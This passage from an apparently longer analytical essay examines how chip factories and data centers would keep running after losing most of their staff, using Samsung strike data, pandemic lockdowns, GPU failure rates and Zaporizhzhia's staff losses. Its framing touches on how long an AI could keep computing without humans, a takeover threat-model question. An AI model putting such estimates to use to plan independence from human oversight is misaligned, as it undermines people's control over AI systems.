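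New production lines are more vulnerable to travel limits than existing ones because they need many visiting specialists at once. SemiAnalysis (2022) reported that Lam Research and KLA, two American equipment makers, had great difficulty delivering machines to China during a lockdown and had to move some expected revenue to the next quarter. A late machine delays the people who install and adjust it. ijiwei's *Samsung suspends operations of its semiconductor factory in Xi’an due to Covid-19* cites an anonymous industry source who said the epidemic had delayed an expansion of Samsung's fabs there. The source did not separate travel limits from other problems, and Yeh's account contradicts the article's headline.

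These delays did not stop the industry from expanding. Infineon's new fab in Villach, Austria, was ready for production on August 3, 2021, ahead of schedule. The Commerce Department cites a forecast that chip companies would invest close to $150 billion in 2021, when they had never before spent more than $115 billion in a year. Border rules slowed some projects, but most equipment engineers could still work somewhere, and many could advise colleagues by video.

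If the engineers had died, fabs would have lost that advice too. The machines would probably have kept running for a while with local maintenance, then stopped one by one as they developed faults nobody on site could diagnose. The lockdowns were too short to show how long this would take. A fab can postpone some maintenance for a month, and in most of these cases normal work resumed before the delay could do much damage.

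### How far the evidence extends

Even at Muar, fewer than 1% of the workers died. If half the staff had died, there would have been about 100 times as many deaths. The plant returned to full production within weeks of losing a chief technician with more than 20 years' experience, presumably because enough of his colleagues knew his work. A plant that lost half its technicians could not count on the survivors knowing the work of those who died.

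The companies also knew that their absent workers would return. King Yuan could plan to catch up after two weeks because its workers were at home on paid leave. Infineon could let unfinished chips accumulate because it expected the Melaka staff to return and finish them. Without enough people to assemble and test them, those chips would have been useless, no matter how many the fabs produced.

Plants in other regions offset some of the losses. Micron used factories and subcontractors elsewhere to replace output from Xi'an, and 87% of the world's assembly and test capacity was outside Malaysia. An extreme pandemic would leave those plants short of staff too. A surviving government could concentrate the remaining experts in a few factories, but it would need people from every essential specialty and a way to get them there.

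The shortage also makes a loss of chip production seem more urgent than it would be after mass death. In 2021 customers wanted more chips than ever and had almost no stock of the scarcest ones. A much smaller population would buy fewer cars and phones and could take working chips from unused equipment. For a time, the survivors might have more chips than they needed, even with every fab closed.

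## What strikes, power cuts and automation reveal about chip factories

During the pandemic, chip plants lost workers to illness, quarantine and government orders at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much output they lost for lack of staff alone. A strike shows the effect of losing staff more clearly, because the machines, materials and electricity remain. A power cut stops the electricity while the workers are still there. Samsung Electronics, the South Korean company that makes the most memory chips, has had both strikes and power cuts.

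### What people still do in an automated fab

A wafer spends about three months in a fab and goes through hundreds of processes, according to 김 in *'HBM부터 지킨다'…삼성전자, 총파업 앞두고 반도체 비상관리*, a Korean news report on Samsung. Some counts run into the thousands because they break the work into smaller steps. Between processes, the wafer travels in a closed carrier that hangs from a vehicle on an overhead rail. Software chooses the next tool, and a robot arm inside the tool takes the wafer out of its carrier and puts it back afterwards.

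Nobody touches the wafers when a chip factory is running normally, but when a tool develops a fault, an engineer has to respond at once. Otherwise wafers pile up in front of the tool, and the yield, the share of chips that work, can fall.

A court ruling contains one of the clearest lists of the work that remains. In May 2026 Samsung asked a court in the city of Suwon to restrict a planned strike. South Korean law requires some work to continue during a strike if stopping it would damage equipment or spoil products. According to 동아일보's *법원 “삼전 노조, 웨이퍼 작업 등에 인력·시간 정상 유지해야”* (2026), the court put these jobs in that category:

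- looking after the pipes inside the tools
- managing the chemicals in the machines that clean masks, the plates that carry the pattern for lithography
- getting wafers out of tools and dealing with wafers that have stalled
- watching for defects and following them up
- running the computer systems of Samsung's AI center

The fab's disaster-prevention, exhaust and drainage systems also had to keep their usual staff.

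The judges accepted that wafers can spoil while they wait. After many processes, a wafer has to reach the next one within a set time, or it may oxidize, collect chemical deposits or etch too far. The plant also has limited space for waiting wafers. Losing a few important tools can therefore ruin wafers that were undamaged when the tools stopped.

Samsung told the court that this protective work needed about 7,000 of its 78,000 chip staff, or 9%, according to 경향신문's *법원 “쟁의 중 평상시 수준 인력 유지해야”*. The union replied that a smaller weekend or holiday crew would be enough. Both sides had a reason to skew their estimates in their own favor. Samsung's figure is for protecting the wafers and machines, and normal production may take more people.

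Even so, it gives a rough idea of how a fab would cope with deaths. If half of Samsung's chip staff died at random, about 3,500 of the 7,000 would survive, and the company could look for 3,500 replacements among the 35,500 other survivors. If 90% died, only 7,800 people would be left in the division, and about 7,100 of them would normally have done other work.

### Small strikes in 2024, a large one in 2026

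Samsung's workers held their first strike on June 7, 2024, when they took a day's leave together. Fortune (2024) reported that union leaders and analysts saw little effect on production. The day fell next to a public holiday, so Samsung may have expected many workers to be away anyway.

A longer strike began on July 8. The union counted 6,540 strikers, more than 5,000 of them in chip equipment, manufacturing or process development. Asia Business Daily reported that Samsung's chip division had about 70,000 employees and that its production lines were running smoothly around the clock. Firstpost reported that the union expected output to suffer because the strikers included people who monitor the automated lines. Two days later the union extended the strike indefinitely, but Samsung still insisted that production would continue without disruption, according to DW's *Samsung union in South Korea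 declares indefinite strike* (2024). TrendForce also expected no problems because Samsung's process was highly automated, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Global Tech Crisis"... Foreign Media Also Focus on Samsung Electronics' General Strike*.

The 5,000 strikers in chip jobs were only about 7% of the division's workers. An employer can cover an absence of that size by using overtime and moving people between jobs, so the strike provides little evidence of how many workers a fab can lose before it fails. TrendForce's statement was also a forecast, made as the strike began.

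A much larger walkout over bonuses followed on April 23, 2026. More than 40,000 workers took part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung narrowly avoids 18-day chip strike after last-minute wage deal*. Many attended a rally and then skipped the night shift, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The union said output during that shift fell by 58% at Samsung's foundry lines, which make chips to other companies' designs, and by 18% at its memory lines. Samsung declined to comment, according to CNA's *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay*. 세계일보's *삼성 노조 “결의대회 하루 만에 파운드리 생산 58% 급감”* includes the union's figures for individual lines.

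| Type of chip | Site | Line | Fall in output, according to the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Giheung | S1 | 74% |
| Foundry | Hwaseong | S3 | 68% |
| Foundry | Pyeongtaek | S5 | 43% |
| Memory | Hwaseong | 15 | 33% |
| Memory | Hwaseong | 16 and 17 | 11% and 13% |
| Memory | Pyeongtaek | P1D, P2D and P3D | 23%, 25% and 11% |
| Memory | Pyeongtaek | P1F and P2F | 10% and 3% |

The newspaper attributes the difference to automation. A foundry line is harder to automate because it makes many different products, and it relies more on skilled staff to step in. A memory line makes large numbers of nearly identical chips.

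These are the most detailed figures on what a fab produces without much of its staff, but they come from a union that was threatening a longer strike and stood to gain from large numbers. The union did not say how many people were missing from each line, so nobody can calculate the output lost per absent worker. If about half the staff were missing from the memory lines, automation made up for most of their absence, since those lines lost the equivalent of an hour and a half of production in eight hours. But over several days, tools would have kept developing faults, and fewer people would have been there to fix them.

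The union planned an 18-day strike from May 21, which would have been a far better test. By mid-May, 43,286 people had signed up, and the chip division had about 77,000 employees, according to 머니투데이's *"-100조" 최악의 시나리오 나왔다… 삼성전자, 비상관리 돌입* (2026). The union's lawyer later expected about 50,500.

ARY News' *Union calls strike at South Korea chip giant Samsung Electronics* (2026) reports that Tom Hsu, an analyst at TrendForce, predicted Samsung's memory production would "remain at full capacity" because its fabs were so automated. He expected any losses to be in other kinds of chips. The union's figures for April, if accurate, suggest he was too optimistic. But the court had by then ordered the union to leave the protective jobs normally staffed, which would have limited the damage.

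Samsung and the union reached a deal the evening before the strike was due to start and signed it on May 27, according to *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각* (권, 2026). The strike never took place, so it remains unclear how much a memory fab would produce over 18 days with more than half its staff gone.

### Slowing production before the staff leave

A week before the planned strike, Samsung began a "warm-down", gradually reducing production to leave the equipment in a stable state. If tools stop suddenly, the temperature and pressure inside them go out of balance, and the company may have to scrap wafers worth hundreds of billions of won (hundreds of millions of dollars), according to 김's *삼성전자 경제적 손실 이미 시작… ‘웜다운’ 작업 착수*. Samsung limited new wafers and prioritized its most valuable products, including the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use. It also reportedly removed about 15,000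 wafer carriers from the automated transport system at Pyeongtaek, presumably to leave room for wafers that might stall.

A pandemic would probably give fabs enough warning to do the same. Shutting down while the engineers were still alive would stop production sooner but leave survivors with machines in better condition.

Restarting takes time even with a full staff. Kim Dong-won, an analyst at KB Securities, estimated that in the worst case Samsung would need another two to three weeks after an 18-day strike to get its automated lines back to normal. That estimate assumes all the strikers return, but after mass death the survivors would have to restart the tools without many of the people who knew them best.

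Output figures also don't measure quality. Samsung executives reportedly warned the union that some customers might refuse chips shipped during a strike because nobody could guarantee their quality, according to ARY News' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike* (2026). The executives were trying to prevent the strike, but the concern is plausible. Workers at a short-staffed fab could process plenty of wafers and discover only in the final tests that many of the chips did not work.

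### What a power cut destroys

In 2018 a power cut stopped Samsung's plant at Pyeongtaek for 28 minutes and cost the company about 50 billion won, or $36 million at 2026 exchange rates, according to *파업 전운 삼전…감산 돌입했다* (장 and 곽, 2026). The article converts this into a loss of about 107 billion won an hour, or 2.6 trillion a day, to suggest what a strike might cost. That conversion is questionable because a power cut probably does much of its damage in the first moments, when it interrupts tools mid-process. More wafers spoil as they wait too long between steps, but the plant contains a limited number of them. After that, each further hour mainly costs the company lost production.

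Recovery can take far longer than the interruption. After the storm of February 2021, Infineon expected its Austin fab to need months to recover, even though its staff were alive and the grid was working again within days. Samsung's Austin fab also stopped. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Electronics union to strike for the first time on June 7* (2024), Samsung has had trouble restarting production after an earlier stoppage, and the delay worsened a chip shortage.

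Unlike a data center, a fab cannot keep working on its generators, because full production uses too much power. The generators mostly protect safety systems and delicate equipment. If the grid failed permanently, chip production would end immediately, no matter how many engineers had survived.

Even an unreliable grid might be enough to end chip production. Suppose a short-staffed grid operator has to cut power to a fab briefly once a week. A town could live with that, but suppose each cut ruins 10% of the wafers inside the fab. A wafer that spends 13 weeks in the plant goes through 13 cuts, so its chance of surviving them all is 0.9¹³, or about 25%, and the fab loses about three-quarters of its output.

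### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The people who keep a fab's yield high rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they have learned from experience and never written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate how much this matters. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. He says thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that prevent a certain problem on a certain machine.

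Lee admits that he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, replies that future AI systems might learn such things through training or by trial and error. Human survivors could also experiment, but each attempt would be slow. If the effect of a change early in the process showed up only in the finished chip, they might wait up to three months to see whether it had worked.

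Training for new American fabs gives some idea of how long living experts who are willing to teach take to pass on their knowledge. *The Silicon Leash*, a personal blog by dnhkng, reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, gave American engineers for its Arizona fab 12 to 18 months of hands-on training in Taiwan. Those engineers could learn in a working fab alongside experienced colleagues. If half the experts died, the survivors could still train people this way, but more slowly because they would also have to run the plant. If all the experts died, trainees would have no teachers and no working fab to learn in.

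The blog also compares TSMC with Samsung, which uses the same ASML lithography machines and has a similar research budget. It puts TSMC's yield on one advanced generation of chips at 80% to 90% or more and Samsung's below 50%, and attributes the gap to TSMC's accumulated experience. These figures are second-hand, since chipmakers rarely publish their yields, and differences in chip and transistor design probably explain part of the gap. But if even part of it comes from experience, thousands of trained engineers with the best machines available can spend years without matching the skill of another company's staff.

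A fab that lost half its engineers would be better off than Lee's imaginary fab, because the survivors would know their own machines. It could concentrate on older, simpler products with higher yields.

### Suppliers that a fab cannot replace

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML makes the machines. An EUV machine produces light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers by firing 50,000 droplets of tin a second and hitting each one twice with a laser. According to the blog, ASML spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing the technology, so survivors would be unlikely to build a substitute quickly.

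An existing fab would not need new machines to keep running, but it would still need ASML's spare parts and field engineers. Fabs could take parts from idle machines for a while, which would help most if many other fabs had already closed.

Chemicals and gases run out sooner. 장 and 곽 report that Samsung has 1,754 suppliers of materials, parts and equipment. A fab uses hundreds of specialty chemicals, and according to the blog, a new supplier of chemicals pure enough for chipmaking needs two to three years to qualify. A fab also uses 2 million to 10 million gallons of ultrapure water a day, according to the same blog. Much of the purification happens at the plant, so it depends on the fab's technicians as well as the city's water supply. Judging by the stocks at Samsung's Xi'an fabs, production could continue for weeks after deliveries stopped.

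### Which need would stop a fab first

If the grid failed, the loss of power would stop a fab before anything else did. If the grid stayed up but everyone left the fab, tool faults would probably end production within days or weeks, well before the chemicals ran out. This is an inference, because no company has published the results of leaving a modern fab to run unattended.

A simple calculation shows why the time could be so short. Intel says a fab has more than 1,200 production tools. Suppose there are 100 types with 12 tools each, every wafer needs every type, and each tool runs for an average of 10 days before it stops and needs a person. Only the total comes from Intel, and the rest is invented for illustration.

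After three days without staff, about a quarter of the tools have stopped. But the faults are spread unevenly, and the worst-hit type of tool typically has only five of its 12 still working. Since every wafer has to pass through that type, the fab can process wafers at only about 40% of its normal rate. After about 11 days, there is an even chance that some type has no working tools left, which would end production. By then, the fab could have finished only the wafers that were within 11 days of completion when the staff left, which are at most about one in eight of those in the plant.

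If tools needed a person every 30 days instead, production would last about a month. A fab with only two tools of some essential type would stop sooner. The calculation leaves out process drift and wafers that spoil while they wait, both of which would reduce the number of working chips before the last tool stopped.

A fab could last much longer with some staff still at work. A few engineers who could clear the most common faults would keep most tools running until the tools needed repairs the engineers did not know how to make. Chemicals and gases would probably run short within months unless the suppliers had also kept enough people. The lack of ASML's engineers and spare parts would matter most in fabs that survived these problems, perhaps after months or a few years.

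## Staffing records and hardware failures in data centers

Once the last fab stops, the only computing left is the installed base, meaning the chips already running. How long they keep working depends partly on the chips and partly on the buildings that power and cool them. A data center employs far fewer people than a fab and automates more of its routine work with software, so it could probably run longer after losing most of its staff.

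### The people in the building

A typical large data center employs about 50 workers, according to Virginia's audit commission, which means roughly a dozen are in the building at any hour. If the data center draws 50 megawatts, it employs about one worker per megawatt. Facilities staff look after the electrical equipment, generators and cooling, and technicians replace failed servers and cables. Most of this work can wait a few hours, unlike balancing a grid.

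Keeping two people in the building around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which ten people can supply by working 34 hours each. A site with 50 workers could therefore lose 80% of them and still have somebody to answer alarms, but that person might not be able to fix the problem. Suppose only four of the 50 know how to repair the high-voltage switches. If each worker independently has an 80% chance of dying, the chance that at least one of those four survives is 59%.

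Many data centers are already short of skilled staff. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), Uptime Institute's annual survey of owners and operators, found that 53% had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier. Skills gaps were most common in electrical work and among junior operations staff, and senior staff are retiring. Junior facilities staff also have the highest turnover (Uptime Institute, 2025), so some of the people on duty are likely to be new.

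Most operators would not let AI control their equipment. In the 2026 survey, 71% would trust a trained AI system to analyze sensor data and alarms, but only 31% would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures, and only 16% would let it reconfigure the electrical and mechanical equipment.

The same survey series provides indirect evidence about whether staff absences during COVID-19 caused outages. In 2020, 74% of operators reported an outage with some impact in the previous three years. The share fell to 69% in 2021 and 60% in 2022, and has fallen every year since. If absences had caused many outages, the share should have risen. But the respondents change from year to year, newer buildings have joined the sample, and data centers probably lost few workers permanently.

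### Why human error is not a case for removing people

Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) report in *Annual outage analysis 2026* that 92% of operators who had suffered a significant outage thought human error had contributed at least slightly. In the July survey, 89% of those with a recent outage said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

The surveys count the outages that happened and leave out those that staff prevented, so a high share of outages involving human error does not show that data centers would run better without people. Suppose 100 equipment faults a year would each cause an outage if nobody responded. Staff fix 98 of them in time, mishandle two, and cause three more outages through carelessness. Human error then contributed to all five of the year's outages, but without staff there would have been 100.

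Many of the errors are omissions. The most common was not following procedures, which 59% of respondents cited. About a quarter cited having too few staff. These problems would get worse if more workers were missing.

Some accidents happen only because people are at work. In late 2025 a mistake during maintenance stopped the cooling at a CyrusOne data center and interrupted global financial trading for 11 hours. In South Korea a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were removing it, and the government permanently lost hundreds of terabytes of data. Changes to network settings are another leading cause of outages. A data center might have fewer outages than usual in the first days after everyone left, because nobody would be working on the equipment or changing its settings. Later, the lack of maintenance would start to cause failures.

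### When the grid fails

When grid power fails, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) run the servers for the minutes until the diesel generators start. Automatic switches then connect the generators to the building. If all of this works, the servers keep running without anyone's help.

Backup power does not always work. Power problems caused 56% of operators' most recent outages with an impact, according to the July survey. Among operators who had suffered power-related outages, 39% named UPS failures as a common cause, 34% named the switches between the grid and the generators, and 28% named the generators themselves. Uptime Institute does not count the grid as a cause, because a data center should be able to carry on without it.

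Most operators have spare equipment for such failures. In the survey, 44% of operators most commonly had two complete sets of power equipment, and another 40% most commonly had one more unit than they needed. A spare covers the first failure, but somebody has to repair the broken unit before another fails.

The switch to backup generators would have to work far more often on an unreliable grid than on a normal one. Suppose it fails once in 100 attempts, and a short-staffed grid goes down briefly every day. The chance that the data center gets through 100 days without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Staff could operate the switch by hand before the batteries ran out, or restart the site afterward. Without them, a single failure could keep the servers off permanently, even if grid power came back an hour later.

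If the grid stays down, fuel limits how long a data center can run. A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a generator turns roughly 40% of that into electricity. A 50-megawatt data center would burn about 12,500 liters an hour, or 300,000 liters a day, enough to fill ten 30,000-liter tanker trucks. A one-gigawatt AI campus running entirely on diesel would need 200 trucks a day.

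A data center with enough fuel for two days at full load, a fairly ordinary amount, can make it last longer by switching off servers. The same fuel lasts about 20 days at 10% of the load and about 100 days at 2%. These figures assume that cooling power falls in proportion to the load and that staff run only as many generators as they need, since large diesel engines run poorly at very light loads. If the site spends its first day at full load, the remaining fuel lasts only ten days at 10%. Engines that run for weeks also need oil and new filters.

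Data centers commonly arrange fuel deliveries in advance, but a contract helps only if the supplier still has fuel and drivers. After mass death, nearly every supplier would be disrupted at once. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk warn that a grid failure can itself disrupt diesel supplies. Donnellan and colleagues also found that 65% of operators include fuel in their risk assessments, but only 39% consider failures that spread through the outside companies they depend on.

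A data center with power can still lose its connection to the outside world. Damage to fiber-optic cables was the leading cause of publicly reported outages in 2025, and such outages tend to last longer because crews have to find and repair the break. A disconnected data center could continue a calculation already stored on its machines, but nobody outside could use the results.

### When the cooling fails

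Servers heat up quickly in a data center that has power but no cooling. A rack, or cabinet of servers, that weighs a metric ton and is mostly metal absorbs roughly 500 kilojoules for each degree Celsius it warms. In the 2026 survey, the most common rack in a data center drew about 11 kilowatts on average. If no heat escaped, such a rack would warm by about 1.3 degrees a minute. Some AI racks draw more than 100 kilowatts, enough to warm the same mass by about 12 degrees a minute.

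If cooling failed, the chips would heat up faster than the metal around them, though cool air and water left in the building would slow the rise. Operators would have minutes to restore cooling, or perhaps less than a minute for the densest racks. Servers slow down and then switch off when they overheat, so a cooling failure would more likely stop them than destroy them.

Backup pumps and chillers can start automatically, and software can move work to a cooler part of the building. But without maintenance, filters clog, coolant leaks and pumps wear out, and eventually the backups fail too. Losing part of the cooling may also shorten the life of the chips. At Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and the GPUs at the top failed more often.

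### Power plants on the campus

Some developers of new AI campuses build their own power plants, often fueled by gas, rather than wait for a grid connection. A plant that can run independently would keep a campus going after the grid collapsed, and it wouldn't need the grid's control-room staff.

A data center campus isolated from the grid would need its own staff to run its power plants. Keeping two operators and a mechanic on duty at a plant at all times takes about 13 people working 40-hour weeks, plus the specialists who overhaul the turbines. The operators would also have to balance supply and demand themselves. AI computing can change its power use abruptly, and the campus would have only a few plants to absorb the change, whereas a grid spreads it over many.

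A campus gas plant would still depend on the workers who keep the pipelines supplied. It would therefore help most if the local grid failed while the gas network kept working. A campus with solar panels and batteries could avoid the need for fuel, but it would have to reduce its computing at night or in bad weather.

There is little experience operating these power plants, and Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk consider their risks unclear, especially where data center owners run them instead of power companies. They add that some large AI training sites were built quickly with relatively little backup equipment, although newer ones tend to have more. Shortages have also led some owners to buy used generators and switches or parts from unproven suppliers, and Uptime Institute believes these purchases contributed to several failures.

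### Faults that software can clear

Computers in a data center fail even when power and cooling are perfect. During Meta's Llama 3 training, a cluster of up to 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and most came from hardware. These figures are from Meta's training log, published in 2024, as reported in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) by Lablup, a company whose software manages AI clusters.

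Lablup's 2025 records cover a smaller cluster of 504 newer GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days. The two clusters had similar rates, at about 17 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs in Meta's and 22 in Lablup's.

Most of these GPUs had not failed permanently. Lablup identified ten of its 17 failures from error codes, and each code has a standard remedy. Two memory errors needed only a restart of the program. Five faults in the links between GPUs and one in a control processor needed a GPU reset. In the last two cases, a GPU had lost contact with its server, and the server needed a reboot. Software can issue the commands for all of these remedies without anyone touching the machine.

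Automatic recovery often failed. Lablup's system tried to restart failed training jobs about every 11 minutes, but only four of 12 series of attempts got the training going again. Most of the others failed because of software or network problems that a restart could not fix. One job failed 30 times in a row. In another case, staff had replaced hardware without renewing its software licenses, so the machines could not rejoin the cluster and the restarts failed for hours. When automatic recovery worked, the median downtime was 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for manual recovery.

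A fault with a simple fix can still persist if nothing prompts staff to apply it. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. One memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring system had prompted anyone to reset the GPU. After another fault, the affected machine took 23 hours to return to service. Even so, the average GPU machine was available 99.5% of the time.

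Cui and colleagues also list eight system-wide outages on Delta, none of which came from a GPU. Three started in the network, two in the file system and one in a power disturbance from a tornado. The other two were for maintenance. Leaving out maintenance, Delta had an outage about every 142 days, and its engineers had to restart the system. If outages arrived at random at that rate and nobody was there to restart it, Delta would have an even chance of stopping for good within about 14 weeks. Six outages on one university machine are a small sample, but they suggest that shared equipment could stop a data center long before most of its chips had failed.

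Some hardware faults need a person to replace a part. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips that recovered from many failures automatically. Its longest uninterrupted run of a large job rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours by early August. But repair time for a broken machine still depended mainly on when the chip supplier could service it.

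Other faults give no clear warning. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that more than 10% of training incidents were hard to detect or trace. Some GPUs occasionally produced wrong results without reporting an error. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty ones. An unattended cluster could keep running for some time while its results became unreliable.

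Engineers also make new clusters more reliable by finding and fixing recurring faults. Those working on the phone maker Vivo's BlueLM model cut their cluster's daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%, according to *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). A campus that lost its staff soon after opening would still have most of its early faults.

### Training stops, but inference can continue

Training a large model is especially sensitive to these failures because thousands of chips work on one calculation and exchange results at every step. If one chip stops, the others have to wait. *MCCL* (2026) gives an example with 100,000 GPUs, each with a network link that fails on average once in five years. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so with 100,000 links the first failure comes after about 26 minutes on average.

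Training programs save their progress regularly and can resume on spare machines until the spares run out. Lablup's cluster had 63 servers for a job that needed 60, so once four servers had permanently failed, the job could not restart unless someone changed it to run on fewer.

Inference, the use of a trained model to answer questions or do other work, can degrade more gradually. An operator typically runs many copies of a model, each on one or a few servers. If one copy fails, the others continue, and users may notice only slower service.

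As servers fail, the number of running model copies falls gradually only if software can regroup the working machines. Suppose each copy needs four servers, and 47% of all servers still work after a year. If the groups are fixed, only 0.47⁴, or about 5%, of the copies still run. If software can regroup any four working servers, about 47% can run. *ReviveMoE* describes a way to continue inference after hardware fails without waiting for the broken machine to return.

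An AI that had lost its human staff might therefore keep running long after it could no longer train a successor, though it could still train smaller models on smaller groups of servers.

### Two years under the sea

Microsoft's *Project Natick* was the best test of servers that nobody could touch. In spring 2018, Microsoft lowered a sealed container with 12 racks of servers to the seabed, 117 feet down, off Scotland's Orkney Islands, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Underwater Data Center A Success; Azure Ahead*. It brought the container up on July 9, 2020.

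Six of the 855 underwater servers failed, compared with eight of 135 in a parallel test on land, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*. These rates, 0.7% and 5.9%, fit Microsoft's statement that the underwater failure rate was one-eighth of the rate on land. TechRadar had earlier reported eight underwater failures, which would make the rate about one-sixth of that on land. With so few failures, chance adds more uncertainty than this discrepancy does. Based on six failures underwater and eight on land, the true underwater rate could plausibly be anywhere from one twenty-fourth to a third of the rate on land.

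Microsoft's researchers thought the servers in the underwater container failed less often than those on land mainly because it was filled with nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and because no one was there to bump the equipment. The experiment cannot separate these two effects. An abandoned data center on land would get only the second benefit, since it would contain ordinary air.

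Natick shows that ordinary servers can run for two years without repairs if they have steady power and cooling. Electricity came from outside and Microsoft's staff monitored the servers throughout, so it is not an example of unattended operation, in which nobody is on site or controls the system remotely. The servers were also not the hot, densely packed GPU machines that train today's AI. TechRadar reports that Microsoft has since stopped building undersea data centers, although the head of its cloud operations told a trade publication that the project had worked.

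### How many chips would be left

Published estimates of how long AI chips last range from one year to ten, partly because some measure how long a chip works and others measure how long it is worth using. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) cites Tim DeStefano, a researcher at Georgetown University, who thinks AI chips may physically last five to ten years but stay economical for only three to five. Operators replace ordinary servers after about 41 months, according to Donnellan and colleagues, usually because better ones are available. If nobody is making new chips, an old one is worth running for as long as it works and has power.

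The shortest estimate is that heavily used GPUs last one to three years, which Shilov, a journalist at Tom's Hardware, reported as the opinion of an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces this estimate to an anonymous investor's social media post. He notes that Google has reported using eight-year-old AI chips, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which first appeared in 2020.

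Titan's records cover a much longer period than those of any current AI cluster, but researchers have drawn very different failure rates from them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an average time to failure of 2.8 years, or about 0.3 failures per GPU a year. At that rate, only about 41% of GPUs would survive three years. Goedecke reads the survival curves for the best-cooled GPUs as showing that over 95% survived that long. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 4,220 first failures of the two main kinds among 19,319 GPUs over nearly seven years, or 22%. That would be about 3.5% a year if every GPU had run for the full period. Many ran for less, so the true rate was higher, but probably not as high as 30%. *GATE*'s average may leave out much of the time that GPUs which never failed would have kept running.

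Titan's failures may also be a poor guide to how newer chips fail. Both main kinds of failure often came from faulty resistors on the circuit boards, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023).

An annual failure rate of 9% lies between these extremes. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, gives 9% for GPUs and 5% for ordinary processors. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* attributes the same 9% to Meta's Llama research. Meta's 419 interruptions, from all causes, amount to about 17% a year. A 9% rate would be about half of them, and a reset may have cleared many of those, so permanent failures could be rarer than 9%.

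Suppose 9% of working chips fail permanently each year, failures are independent, and nobody repairs anything. The share of chips still working after t years is 0.91ᵗ. AI servers commonly contain eight GPUs, so the share of servers with all eight still working is 0.91⁸ᵗ.

| Years | Chips still working | Servers with all eight chips | Servers with at least six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 47% | 97% |
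| 3 | 75% | 10% | 69% |
| 5 | 62% | 2% | 37% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.05% | 4% |

More than half the servers would fail within a year if one dead chip made a server useless, but 97% would still be useful if software could work around two dead chips in each. At these rates, Lablup's cluster would lose its fourth server after about a month and could no longer run its 60-server job.

The strict rule implies that about 6% of servers fail each month, slightly more than the 2% to 5% IBM reported. If IBM's rates apply to servers and nobody repairs them, between 54% and 78% would still work after a year, and between 5% and 30% after five years.

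The calculation leaves out processors, fans, power supplies and network switches, which can also stop a server if they fail. Adding two ordinary processors with a 5% failure rate lowers the one-year figure from 47% to 42%. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but chips may fail more often as they age.

Even a few surviving technicians could keep many more GPUs in use by taking working ones out of broken servers and combining them. After five years, they might still be using most of the 62% of GPUs that worked, instead of only those in the 2% of servers that had never lost one. If the survivors needed only a small part of the old computing capacity, they could also keep some servers switched off as spares.

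## Places that lost much of their skilled workforce

COVID-19 and strikes kept workers away for weeks or months, and nearly all of them came back. In a few places, skilled workers have left for years or for good, or have been absent in larger numbers. One of these places was the largest nuclear power plant in Europe, but none was a chip factory or a data center.

### Zaporizhzhia, where most of the staff left

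Russian forces took control of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southeastern Ukraine on March 4, 2022. About 11,500 people had worked there before the war. By February 2024 the plant's Russian operator employed 4,500 and was considering another 940 applications, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Update 209* (2024). The agency has had inspectors at the plant since September 2022.

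The plant had therefore lost 61% of its staff in two years, even after Russia sent some of its own people. Its managers told the inspectors that Russian nuclear plants normally employ far fewer people than Ukrainian ones, so they may not have wanted to fill every vacancy. Some of the losses were sudden. On February 1, 2024, the plant barred everyone who still worked for Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company. The US Department of Energy (2024) cites reports that this removed about 120 people who had refused Russian contracts.

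The plant lost an even larger share of its reactor operators. It once had 159 licensed specialists, the only people allowed to operate the reactors directly. According to Energoatom, 122 of them left and another 15 refused to sign Russian contracts. That leaves 22, a loss of 86%. Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators* quotes an Energoatom adviser as saying that training for the job takes about ten years.

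Those 22 cannot be the only people running the control rooms. In the summer of 2025, inspectors found at least three authorized staff in each of the six rooms. Keeping those 18 positions filled around the clock takes 3,024 hours of work a week, which would be 137 hours for each of the 22. Most of the staff must have Russian authorization instead. Energoatom wants the plant back, so it has reason to stress the shortage. Its count is a better measure of how much experience the plant has lost than of how many positions are unfilled.

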